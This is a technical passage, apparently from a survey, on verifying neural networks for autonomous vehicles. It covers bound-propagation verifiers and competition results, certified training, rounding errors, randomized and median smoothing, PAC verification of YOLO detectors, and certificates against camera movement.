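α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, even though VGG-16 has about 78 times as many weights as the largest sign network. The difficulty of a proof evidently depends less on the number of weights than on how many ReLUs the perturbation can make unstable, and some of the VGG-16 tasks change only a single pixel. Fifteen of the proofs took less than half a minute each, while the other three took more than 17 minutes each.

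In the benchmark with a car ahead, the perturbation set consists of images from a generator network rather than a pixel ball. The generator produces a camera image from an input distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. This allows large, realistic changes to the image, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

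### The gap to a full-size detector

Liu and colleagues estimate that bound propagation on a YOLO detector with 640 × 640 images would need more than 5,000 GB of memory, about 200 times the 24 GB of graphics memory on the machine that α,β-CROWN used. Plain intervals should need far less, so the estimate makes more sense for methods that keep linear expressions. A straightforward program for such a method stores one coefficient for every pair of a layer value and an input value. If a layer has as many values as the image, about 1.2 million, the table of coefficients has 1.5 trillion entries and takes up roughly 6,000 GB. The same calculation for a 52 × 52 image gives about 0.26 GB. The difference is so large because the table grows with the square of the number of pixel values, and the larger image has 151 times as many.

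Verifiers can sometimes work around the memory limit. A full table for the first layer of VGG-16 would need about 1,900 GB, but α,β-CROWN managed with 24 GB. Verifiers can skip ReLUs that are already stable, process the others in batches, and use the fact that each value in an early image-processing layer depends on only a small patch of the image. Unstable ReLUs are another obstacle, because a detector with more than a million free pixel values tends to have a very large number of them. The competition includes no full-size detector, and Liu and colleagues therefore turn to sampling.

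Driving VLAs are even further beyond what these methods can verify. They use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. One competition benchmark uses two small transformers that classify 32 × 32 images and have at most 76,000 weights each. When each pixel value could change by up to 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has about 450,000 times as many weights as the larger of these networks.

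### Networks that read distances instead of pixels

Some networks in a vehicle do not take images as input. A planner, for example, may receive a list of 30 objects with a position, speed, size and heading for each, which comes to about 200 numbers. Networks like this are easier to verify, partly because they are usually small and so have fewer ReLUs to split. Their inputs also have physical units, so an engineer can write "each distance is accurate to within 10 cm" directly as a perturbation set. Unsafe outputs are easy to describe too, such as full throttle with the wheel turned hard to the left.

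If the network has very few inputs, the verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. In the earlier example, halving both ranges gives four small boxes, and plain intervals are enough to prove that y is at least 0.05 in each. With five inputs, halving every range gives 32 boxes. With the 8,112 pixel values of a 52 × 52 colour image, the number of boxes has more than 2,400 digits.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. When researchers first verified these networks, a single property could take days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes per property. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

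In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied a verifier called Marabou to a network that parks a simulated Audi. The network receives 305 LiDAR distances, 61 from each of the last five moments, and some signals from the vehicle. It outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse commands. The researchers took three recorded situations with a risk of collision and described two dangerous outputs for each. In one situation, a car was parked on either side of the target space, and the dangerous outputs were at least 90% throttle with a sharp turn to the left or right. Marabou reported that none of the six outputs was possible.

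This result is much weaker than it sounds. The inputs were three fixed recordings, and a network without randomness has only one output for a fixed input, so running it once on each recording would have shown the same thing. For the tests with noise, Bellotti and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations per setting, which gives failure rates rather than proofs. In one of these tests, 11% of the cases led to the forbidden acceleration to the left. At higher noise levels the car often stayed where it was, which the researchers regard as safe because the system could then ask the driver to take over.

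They leave proofs over ranges of inputs to future work. Such a proof would let each of the 305 distances vary by, say, 5 cm and show that no combination produces the dangerous command. The success with ACAS Xu suggests this could be feasible for a network of modest size, but 305 inputs are too many to split one by one, so the verifier would have to split ReLUs instead.

Even a complete proof for a decision network would take as given the distances or objects that the network receives. If the detector upstream misses a pedestrian, the decision network's input may lie far outside the perturbation set, where the certificate does not apply. Proving that a car stays safe over time also requires a model of how it moves.

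### Training a network so that it can be verified

Engineers can make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. In certified training, they compute bounds on the margin at each training step and reward the network for keeping the lower bound high. A method called MTL-IBP mixes two penalties, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − w) × loss on an attacked image + w × loss computed from the interval bounds

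The first term makes successful attacks rarer, and the second steers training toward weights that keep the intervals narrow. Intervals are loose, but they take so little computation that they can be calculated millions of times.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way for the 2026 competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for the networks of standard width:

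| Images and permitted change | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

An ordinary modern classifier labels well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With certified training for 8/255, the network gets 43 out of 100 undisturbed images wrong, and only 35 come with a certificate. A network with that error rate would be unusable in a car. Neither CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 68% and 40% that Li and colleagues had found by August 2022. The comparison is rough because their survey also covered other ways of certifying a network, but it doesn't suggest rapid progress.

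The time limit can also distort the comparison between networks. A wider version of the network for 2/255 was correct on more clean images (85.4%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.3%), because the verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wider network would have reached 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The wider network's lower certified accuracy may therefore reflect longer verification time rather than lower robustness.

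Certified training and better verifiers depend on each other. Kaulen chose 60 tasks of varying difficulty from these networks as a competition benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, more than any other tool.

### When a proof is wrong

The mathematics behind these verifiers uses real numbers, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it before adding 1 gives the correct answer of 1. A verifier makes millions of such calculations. If the lower bound on a margin comes out as 0.000001, rounding errors may have pushed it above zero.

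A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the network in the car also rounds its results, and a different chip may add the same numbers in a different order. A certificate for the ideal network with a margin of 0.000001 therefore gives little assurance about the network on the chip. It is safer to require a margin clearly larger than any plausible rounding error.

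Rounding had also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the perturbation set, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie inside the set, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on the input themselves, using a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that claimed a proof.

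The cruise-control benchmark seems to contain such a borderline case. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 tasks, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property therefore has both a proof and a reported counterexample. None of the tools lost points, as the rules prescribe if the extra counterexample is valid only within the tolerance.

Verifiers can also have programming errors, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, tests for them with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. A tool that reports a proof in one of these cases has a bug. On the benchmark's 60 tasks, Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT gave eight. α,β-CROWN's mistake was probably an invalid counterexample and not a false proof, because no tool established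 the true answer to that task. For a safety argument, a false proof is worse than an invalid counterexample because it hides a danger rather than wasting time.

The competition's penalties don't distinguish between these two kinds of error. False proofs also go unpenalized when no tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and a search for extreme values. Its developer acknowledges that its "proved" verdicts are unsound, yet SobolBox gave 204 of them in the main track and received only two penalties.

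The benchmark with the two small transformers has the same weakness. Its designers removed almost all the cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would get full marks. A tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, in just over a second each, while α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of them. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

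Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to supply proofs that others can check too. For branch and bound, such a proof could list the branches and the linear bounds that close each one. A small independent program would then confirm that the branches cover the whole perturbation set and that every bound is correct. The safety argument would depend on that program instead of a large verifier written by people or an AI agent.

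## Certificates obtained by sampling noisy inputs

Bound propagation must track the perturbation set through every layer of a network, which takes too much memory for a full-size detector. Sampling methods instead run the whole network on many noisy copies of an input and draw a statistical conclusion from the outputs. A larger network makes them slower but doesn't loosen the guarantee.

Randomized smoothing and PAC verification use the samples differently. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with an aggregate of many noisy runs and certifies that the aggregate withstands every small change to the input, including an attacker's. PAC verification leaves the network as it is and puts an upper bound on how often random noise makes it fail.

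### Randomized smoothing step by step

Take a network f that labels cropped images of road signs. Its smoothed version g outputs the label that f gives most often across noisy copies of the image, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing g's answer. Their procedure is:

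1. Train f on noisy images, because an ordinary network often mislabels images with this much noise.
2. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label, say "stop sign".
3. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of "stop sign" under the noise, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above 1/2, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

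Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 means that 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The formula is for two classes, "stop sign" and everything else. It is still valid with more classes, but a separate upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class can give a larger radius.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and f classifies 99,100 of the 100,000 copies as "stop sign". Then p is about 0.99 and R = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.58 can change g's output, unless the sample was among the 0.1% that give too high a value for p.

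The proof considers the worst network that fits the count. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. Among all networks that answer "stop sign" on a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most copies has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. On the moved cloud, this network still answers "stop sign" with probability

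Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, an attack with a norm of 0.3 leaves at least 87% of the noisy copies with the right label. The argument assumes nothing about the inside of f, so it works for any architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is the best possible for anyone who knows only the class probabilities.

The number of samples limits the radius too. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, and R can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in the example. A larger σ raises this ceiling but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the trade-off looked like this:

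| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At the time, no other certified defence worked on images of this size. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. An answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, because 100 noisy copies were usually enough to find the winning label. With so few copies, however, the program abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make abstentions more common with a change just inside the radius that leaves the vote almost tied, and for a car approaching a stop sign, an abstention could be nearly as bad as a wrong label.

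### Why the guarantee shrinks on large images

A radius of 0.58 corresponds to 148 brightness steps on the 0–255 scale. A colour image of 64 × 87 pixels has 16,704 values, so the radius allows an equal change of 148/√16,704, or about 1.1 steps, to each value. For a 640 × 640 image, it allows 0.13 steps per value, so the certificate doesn't cover a one-step change in overall brightness.

More noise would enlarge the radius. But with p still at 0.99, σ would have to be about 477 steps to cover a change of one step in every value of the 640 × 640 image. That is almost twice the range from black to white.

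Cohen and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem than it seems, because an image with more pixels remains recognisable under more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. Averaging 16 × 16 blocks would cut the 477 steps to about 30, but would leave an image of only 40 × 40 blocks. A stop sign that fills the frame might still be recognisable, but a distant pedestrian 30 pixels tall would be about two blocks high. Higher resolution therefore helps least with small objects, which a car needs to detect early.

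Several groups looked for a better kind of noise and instead proved that changing the noise can't help much. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that any noise distribution that gives ℓ∞ robustness for every possible network must have a variance that grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, so on large enough images the noise obscures the content. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that methods using only the probability of the right label can't certify a useful share of images at an ℓ∞ radius larger than the order of 1/√d, for d pixel values. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, and *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also finds it essentially the best choice.

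These limits do not rule out methods that use more information than one probability, but few such methods exist. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, counts only two works that try to solve the dimension problem rather than analyse it. One reduces the dimension of the input, and the other samples from a second noise distribution. A later method, in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and uses the results to derive an ℓ2 radius for the full image. All of this work concerns classifiers, but an autonomous vehicle must also locate objects.

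### Median smoothing for boxes

A detector outputs coordinates, so the results of the noisy runs can't simply be combined by majority vote. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead takes the median of each coordinate. A few runs that place the box on the far side of the image barely affect the median, though they would distort the mean.

To see how far an attacker can move the median, fix a threshold and ask whether the left edge of the box lies below it. That is a yes-or-no question, so the argument for classifiers limits how much the probability of "yes" can change. For every change with an ℓ2 norm below ε, the p-th percentile stays between two other percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

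lower percentile = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

upper percentile = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ )

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ = 1.44. For the median, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 0, so the limits are Φ(−1.44) and Φ(1.44), the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. In a sorted list of 2,000 noisy runs, these are roughly the 150th and 1,850th values. Allowing for sampling error at 99.999% confidence widens the limits to about the 100th and 1,900th values.

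Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the limits allow each edge of the median box to be up to 4 pixels off. Combining the lowest and highest values of the four coordinates gives 16 boxes, one of which has the lowest IoU with the true box that the limits allow. Here it is the smallest box, 32 × 92 pixels, with an IoU of 0.74. If the required IoU is 0.5, the position is certified. The label is treated as a fifth coordinate, and its lower and upper limits must agree.

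Before computing medians, the program must match the boxes from different noisy runs, because the detector lists them in no fixed order and sometimes adds or drops one. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by label and by region of the image, then sort them by location within each group. They also put a denoising network in front of the detector so they don't have to retrain it.

The results were far too weak for driving. They were measured in average precision (AP), a standard detector score that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. On everyday photographs, smoothing lowered the AP of YOLOv3 from 48.7% to about 32% even without an attack. The certified AP, which is guaranteed under any attack within the radius, was about 4.2%. Without the denoiser, it was 0.4%. Two detectors with a higher AP than YOLOv3 before smoothing had certified APs below 2%.

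The smoothed detector may be much more robust than 4.2% suggests, since the 20-step attack that Chiang and colleagues tried reduced its recall (the share of objects it finds) by only 1.1%. But they tried only one attack, and a stronger one might reduce recall further. Later work extends median smoothing to other inputs. COMMIT, for example, applies it to detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data.

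### Smoothing trajectory predictors

The dimension problem almost disappears for networks that predict where road users will go, because their input is a short list of positions. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) smooths pedestrian predictors that take in eight past positions, 0.4 seconds apart, and predict the next twelve. For one pedestrian, that is 16 input numbers instead of 1.2 million.

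One method certifies pedestrian trajectory predictors by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the past positions and running the predictor on each noisy version. A prediction is safe if its average distance from the path the pedestrian really took is at most s. If p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy run is safe, the certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p). Since most predictors produce several possible paths, a noisy run can be counted as safe in two ways. The weaker definition requires only the best of 20 predictions to be within s. The stronger one requires 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of the paths the predictor might generate are within s.

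The best-of-20 version was tested on 500 samples from a set of pedestrian recordings, with 10,000 noisy runs each. Smoothing reduced the average error of a predictor called Trajectron++ from 0.29 m to between 0.26 m and 0.28 m. The error of another predictor, MemoNet, rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m at the highest noise level. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reductions in error come from a clustering step that removes stray predictions.

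For the stricter version, they report certified radii for individual pedestrians. This is one of them, with σ = 0.3 m and 1,000 noisy runs:

| Predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

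The repeated 0.73 m is the largest radius that 1,000 samples can certify at this noise level, so the true radius could be larger. Spread over eight positions, it allows an error of about 26 cm in each, which is realistic for tracking. Any other pedestrians in the input share the same 0.73 m. The safety thresholds are loose, however, because a pedestrian 2 m from the predicted path may be in the lane instead of on the pavement.

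These certificates also depend on knowing the pedestrian's true future path, so engineers can compute them for recordings but not while the car is driving. The best-of-20 version even uses the true path to choose the best prediction, so a planner that received all 20 wouldn't know which one the guarantee covers. Furthermore, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy runs stay safe under attack, which doesn't quite guarantee that the single representative path the smoothed predictor outputs will stay safe.

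Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, measured what smoothing achieves against actual attacks, without computing certificates. In their roundabout recordings from Germany, an attacking driver alters the car's past path by up to a set distance, using only movements that a real car could make. The defence averages just 20 noisy runs. It adds the noise either to the positions or to the underlying control inputs, such as acceleration, which keeps the noisy paths physically plausible. These are the average errors with the lowest noise level, 0.25 m:

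| Predictor and noise | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, none | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 6.34 m |
| Trajectron++, positions | 0.34 m | 1.41 m | 2.71 m |
| Trajectron++, controls | 0.53 m | 2.82 m | 4.88 m |
| Trajectron++, controls, also in training | 0.38 m | 0.49 m | 1.10 m |
| ADAPT, none | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.75 m |
| ADAPT, positions | 1.50 m | 1.58 m | 1.64 m |
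| ADAPT, controls | 0.49 m | 0.54 m | 0.57 m |

Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, when there is no attack. That holds for ADAPT with control noise. With position noise, however, ADAPT was less accurate on clean data than the unprotected version was under the strongest attack. The error of Trajectron++ on these recordings roughly tripled in the best case. A developer would therefore have to test each combination of predictor and noise.

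Averaging has another drawback when there are several likely futures. If an oncoming car will either turn left across the junction now or wait, the average of the two predicted paths has the car creeping into the middle of the junction, which neither prediction contains. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sorting the noisy predictions into clusters, such as "turns" and "waits", then discarding the extreme values in each cluster and averaging the rest. The smoothed predictor outputs one of the cluster averages at random, with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the samples. The certificate gives a lower bound, valid for every input change within an ℓ2 radius, on the probability that the output falls inside a set of boxes, one per cluster.

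The test used 200 left-turn situations from a driving simulator. The simulated car went ahead if the predictor gave a probability of more than 95% that the other driver would wait. A decision counted as risky if the car went ahead and the other driver turned. The rate of risky decisions was 2.5% with clustering, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with averaging after removing outliers. Removing outliers probably did worse because it can delete the less likely future altogether. Clustering did better because a predictor that keeps both futures gives a probability above 95% less often, so the car waits more.

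Clustering also brought the smoothed distribution 27% closer to that of the noisy original predictor than averaging without outliers did, and 19% closer than plain averaging did. This closeness measures how well smoothing preserves the predictor's uncertainty, not how accurate its predictions are. The certificate covers one prediction at a time. The section on whole vehicles covers conformal prediction and smoothing for policies that act over many steps.

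### PAC verification of an unmodified YOLO detector

Liu and colleagues use samples to verify the original detector, including non-maximum suppression, the step that discards overlapping boxes. They aim to show that an object doesn't disappear under random noise, meaning that at least one final box has the right label and enough overlap with the true box.

The first step estimates the range of the network's outputs. The program runs the network on 30,000 noisy copies of the image and records, for each output number, the largest deviation from its value on the original image. This gives a range for every output, but some further noisy image could fall outside it. The program therefore draws a fresh set of samples and finds the smallest factor c by which it must stretch all the ranges together to contain every new output. Because c is the only unknown, the number of fresh samples doesn't depend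 on how many outputs the network has:

n ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

For α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the three terms are 1,381.6, 2 and 1,059.7, so 2,444 samples are enough. At least 99% of noisy images then produce outputs inside the stretched ranges, with 99.9% confidence. Bounding the overlap of all 25,200 candidate boxes separately would take more than 11 million samples for a 98% guarantee with 98% confidence.

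In the second step, an optimisation program checks non-maximum suppression for every output within the ranges. It looks for a candidate box that always has the right label, enough confidence and enough overlap with the true box, and that no badly placed rival could remove. If the good box's confidence is always between 0.80 and 0.90 and the rival's is between 0.60 and 0.75, the rival can never remove the good box. If the rival's confidence could reach 0.85, the check may fail. This step involves no sampling and takes about five seconds per object.

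A failed check may be a false alarm, because the ranges also contain combinations of outputs that the network never produces. In the third step, the program uses samples to estimate the distance from the combination that caused the failure to the nearest real output of the network. It removes a ball of that radius around that combination from the set of possible outputs and repeats the check. Each repetition weakens the guarantee slightly, so Liu and colleagues repeat the check only once. With all three steps, they use 37,000 samples per object and guarantee, with at least 98% confidence, that at most 2% of noisy images make the object disappear.

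The experiments covered eight YOLO models and 100 everyday photographs, with uniform noise of up to one or two brightness steps per pixel value. Verification took between 43 and 147 seconds on average, apparently per photograph, on a server with eight graphics processors. As a check, each model was run on a million further noisy versions, and between 98.6% and 100% of the certified detections passed.

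Liu and colleagues call this percentage "certified robust accuracy", but unlike certified accuracy in the usual sense, it leaves out the objects that the method failed to certify. Based on their counts, the usual figure for YOLO11x, the model that took longest to verify, is 71% (about 374 of 527 objects) with noise of up to one step and 62% (about 325) with noise of up to two. Most of the objects that the method failed to certify also failed the million-sample test, presumably in many cases because the detector misses them even without noise.

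A much simpler test gives the same guarantee for a single object. Engineers can run the complete detector, including non-maximum suppression, on 194 noisy images. If it finds the object in all of them, the (1 − α)ⁿ rule for PAC guarantees gives 98% confidence that at most 2% of noisy images make the object disappear. The longer method's reduction from 11 million samples to 37,000 is therefore less impressive for the basic question of whether noise makes a pedestrian disappear. The longer method does also check output combinations that no sample produced. Engineers can reuse its output ranges for other properties, and Liu and colleagues adapt its second step to false detections and wrong labels.

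The noise in these tests was also very mild. Uniform noise of up to one step has a standard deviation of about 0.6 steps, which is probably less than many cameras produce at night. Liu and colleagues chose small limits because, with larger ones, a few samples were often enough to find a failure. They also verified 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, with noise of at most one third or two thirds of a step. A camera that stores whole numbers from 0 to 255 can't record a change that small. The method could in principle handle stronger and more realistic noise, since it works for any distribution one can sample from, but fewer detections would pass.

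### What an attacker can still do

A PAC guarantee with α = 0.02 allows one noisy image in fifty to fail and doesn't limit how bad the failures are. An attacker who knows the weights can use the network's gradient to find a failing image. The linear stop-sign detector described earlier would pass any practical number of random samples, but an attacker can make it miss the sign by changing each value by one step. Drawing more samples and lowering α to one in a million wouldn't help, because the harmful images could be even rarer than that.

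Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They compared their lower bounds on IoU with the lowest IoU that a 20-step gradient attack could find within the same limits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two differed by 0.42 to 0.53 on average. A lower bound that held against attackers could not exceed the IoU that an attack achieved, and most of this gap is probably the extra damage that a deliberate attack does. Liu and colleagues instead treat a small difference as evidence of a tight bound.

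However, they target sensor noise and argue that robustness with high probability is acceptable in practice, while robustness to every possible change usually reduces performance too much. The fall in YOLOv3's AP from 48.7% to 32% under median smoothing supports the claim about performance. It is less clear whether 98% is acceptable. At ten frames per second, it would allow one failure every five seconds on average if the noise were independent from frame to frame. A tracker can compensate for a single missed frame, but some noise, such as a fixed pattern from a hot sensor, persists across frames and could hide the same object in all of them.

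### Running costs on a vehicle

The two approaches also place very different demands on the computer in the car:

| | Smoothing | PAC verification |
|---|---|---|
| Certified system | The combined answer from many noisy runs | The original network |
| Threat covered | Any change within an ℓ2 radius, including attacks | Noise from a chosen distribution, apart from a share α |
| Runs per frame in the car | About 20 to 2,000 | 1 |
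| When the main cost arises | On every frame | Once, before deployment |

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed network, so the car has to run that version all the time, even if engineers computed the certificates in advance. Median smoothing with 2,000 runs per frame needs 20,000 detector runs per second for a camera that records ten frames per second. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, their server took between about 450 and 620 seconds for a million runs, or roughly 2,000 runs per second. That is enough for one smoothed frame per second from one camera, while a car may have six or eight cameras. Newer processors and smaller detectors would narrow the gap, but the loss in accuracy from smoothing would remain.

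Liu and colleagues estimate that randomized smoothing would need 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255. This estimate is too high because they assume noise with a standard deviation σ of only one sixth of the radius. With σ = 0.25, the same radius requires p to exceed only about 0.51, which takes far fewer samples. The main difficulty is that the detector then has to work under heavy noise.

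PAC verification adds no computation on the car, but its certificates apply only to recorded images with labeled ground-truth boxes. Smoothing a classifier doesn't require the correct label, so a car could in principle compute a certified radius for a scene it has never encountered. However, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image, which is too slow for use while driving.

Smoothing is much more practical for trajectory predictors, because the input is small and Schumann and colleagues got useful results from 20 runs, which a graphics processor can handle as one batch. However, their defence has no certificate. If all 20 runs agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.71, and the certified radius would be about 0.55σ, or 14 cm for noise of 0.25 m. That radius would limit the combined change to all the positions in the input.

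## Certifying against camera movement and changes in object position

Smoothing works better for trajectory predictors than for image models because a trajectory predictor's input is only a few numbers. Certifying against a small error in the camera's angle similarly involves few variables. Almost every pixel value may change, but all the changes depend on one unknown angle, so a verifier can search a range of angles instead of all images within a set distance of the original.

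### One angle and a million pixel values

Suppose a camera produces images 640 pixels wide and has a 60° field of view. Its focal length f, measured in pixels, is 320/tan 30°, or about 554. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ (yaw), the pixel in column u shows what used to be in column

u₀ = c + f · tan( ψ + arctan((u − c)/f) )

where c is the centre column. A turn of 1° moves the content by about 10 pixels in the middle of the image and 13 at the edges. Even a one-pixel shift changes some values on a stop sign by 180 steps, and an ℓ∞ ball that large also contains a plain grey image. As with fog, a proof for the whole ball is therefore impossible.

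A verifier could instead compute the range of each pixel value over all angles from 0° to 1°. These ranges are tighter than the ball, but they lose the connection between pixels. Take a white line, one pixel wide, that moves sideways by one pixel, which corresponds to a turn of about 0.1°. If s is the completed share of this move, then

value at the old position = 220 − 180s

value at the new position = 40 + 180s

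Separate ranges allow both values to be 40, which erases the line. The formulas rule that out because the two values always add up to 260. Certifying over the parameter means giving the verifier formulas like these, with s as the only free input. The verifier can also split a 5° range into fifty pieces and certify each one separately, which would be infeasible with a million pixel ranges.

### From camera position to pixel bounds

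Durand and colleagues start with a textbook formula for two views of a flat surface:

H = K ( R − t nᵀ/d ) K⁻¹

H is a 3 × 3 matrix, called a homography, that maps each point in the first image to its position in the second. K contains the focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, and t is its change of position. The vector n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance from the camera. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and n and d drop out of the formula, so the result for rotation also holds for pedestrians and other objects that aren't flat. A change of position is harder because near objects move across the image more than distant ones, and the formula handles this only for a flat surface at a known distance.

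For each pixel of the new image, the program uses the inverse of H to find the matching point in the original. This point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest values. It repeats this for a sample of angles and fits straight lines just below and just above the sampled values. Several lines on each side let the bounds follow a pixel that brightens and then darkens.

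These lines are correct at the sampled angles, but the true value could cross them in between. Durand and colleagues close this gap with a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the difference between the line and the pixel value can change. Let J be the height of the lower line above the true value, so that J is negative when the line is safely below. Between two samples at κ₁ and κ₂,

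J ≤ (J₁ + J₂)/2 + L(κ₂ − κ₁)/2

Suppose the samples are 0.1° apart, L is 100 brightness steps per degree, and the line is 2 steps too low at one sample and 4 at the other. The bound is −3 + 5 = 2, so the line might be up to 2 steps too high somewhere between them. The program could lower the line by 2 steps or first check the midpoint. If the line is 3 steps too low there, the bounds for the two halves are 0 and −1, and the line can stay where it is. The program keeps splitting until the possible error is small enough, then moves the line by the remaining error.

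The proof depends on L being large enough. If L is too small, the true value can cross the bound, and every later step would then rest on a false premise. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their code because it had left the slope of the fitted line out of L. Their correction note lists no changed results.

VENUS, an existing verifier, turns the network and the bounds into an optimisation problem with a binary variable for each unstable ReLU. Other verifiers could use the same bounds. VENUS is complete, but the bounds still allow some images that no camera angle produces.

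### Certified, not certified and shown to fail

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images each from three collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. These are the shares of images with a certificate:

| Camera change | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
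| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The zeros do not show that the sign network fails whenever the camera moves. VENUS ran out of time in 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases, leaving them undecided. (A supplementary table lists no timeouts for this network, so the count may be wrong.) In the other cases, VENUS may have found a violation among the extra images that satisfy the bounds but that no camera would record. Showing a real failure requires computing the image for a particular camera position and running the network on it. Durand and colleagues don't report doing this, although they call some of the networks "highly vulnerable".

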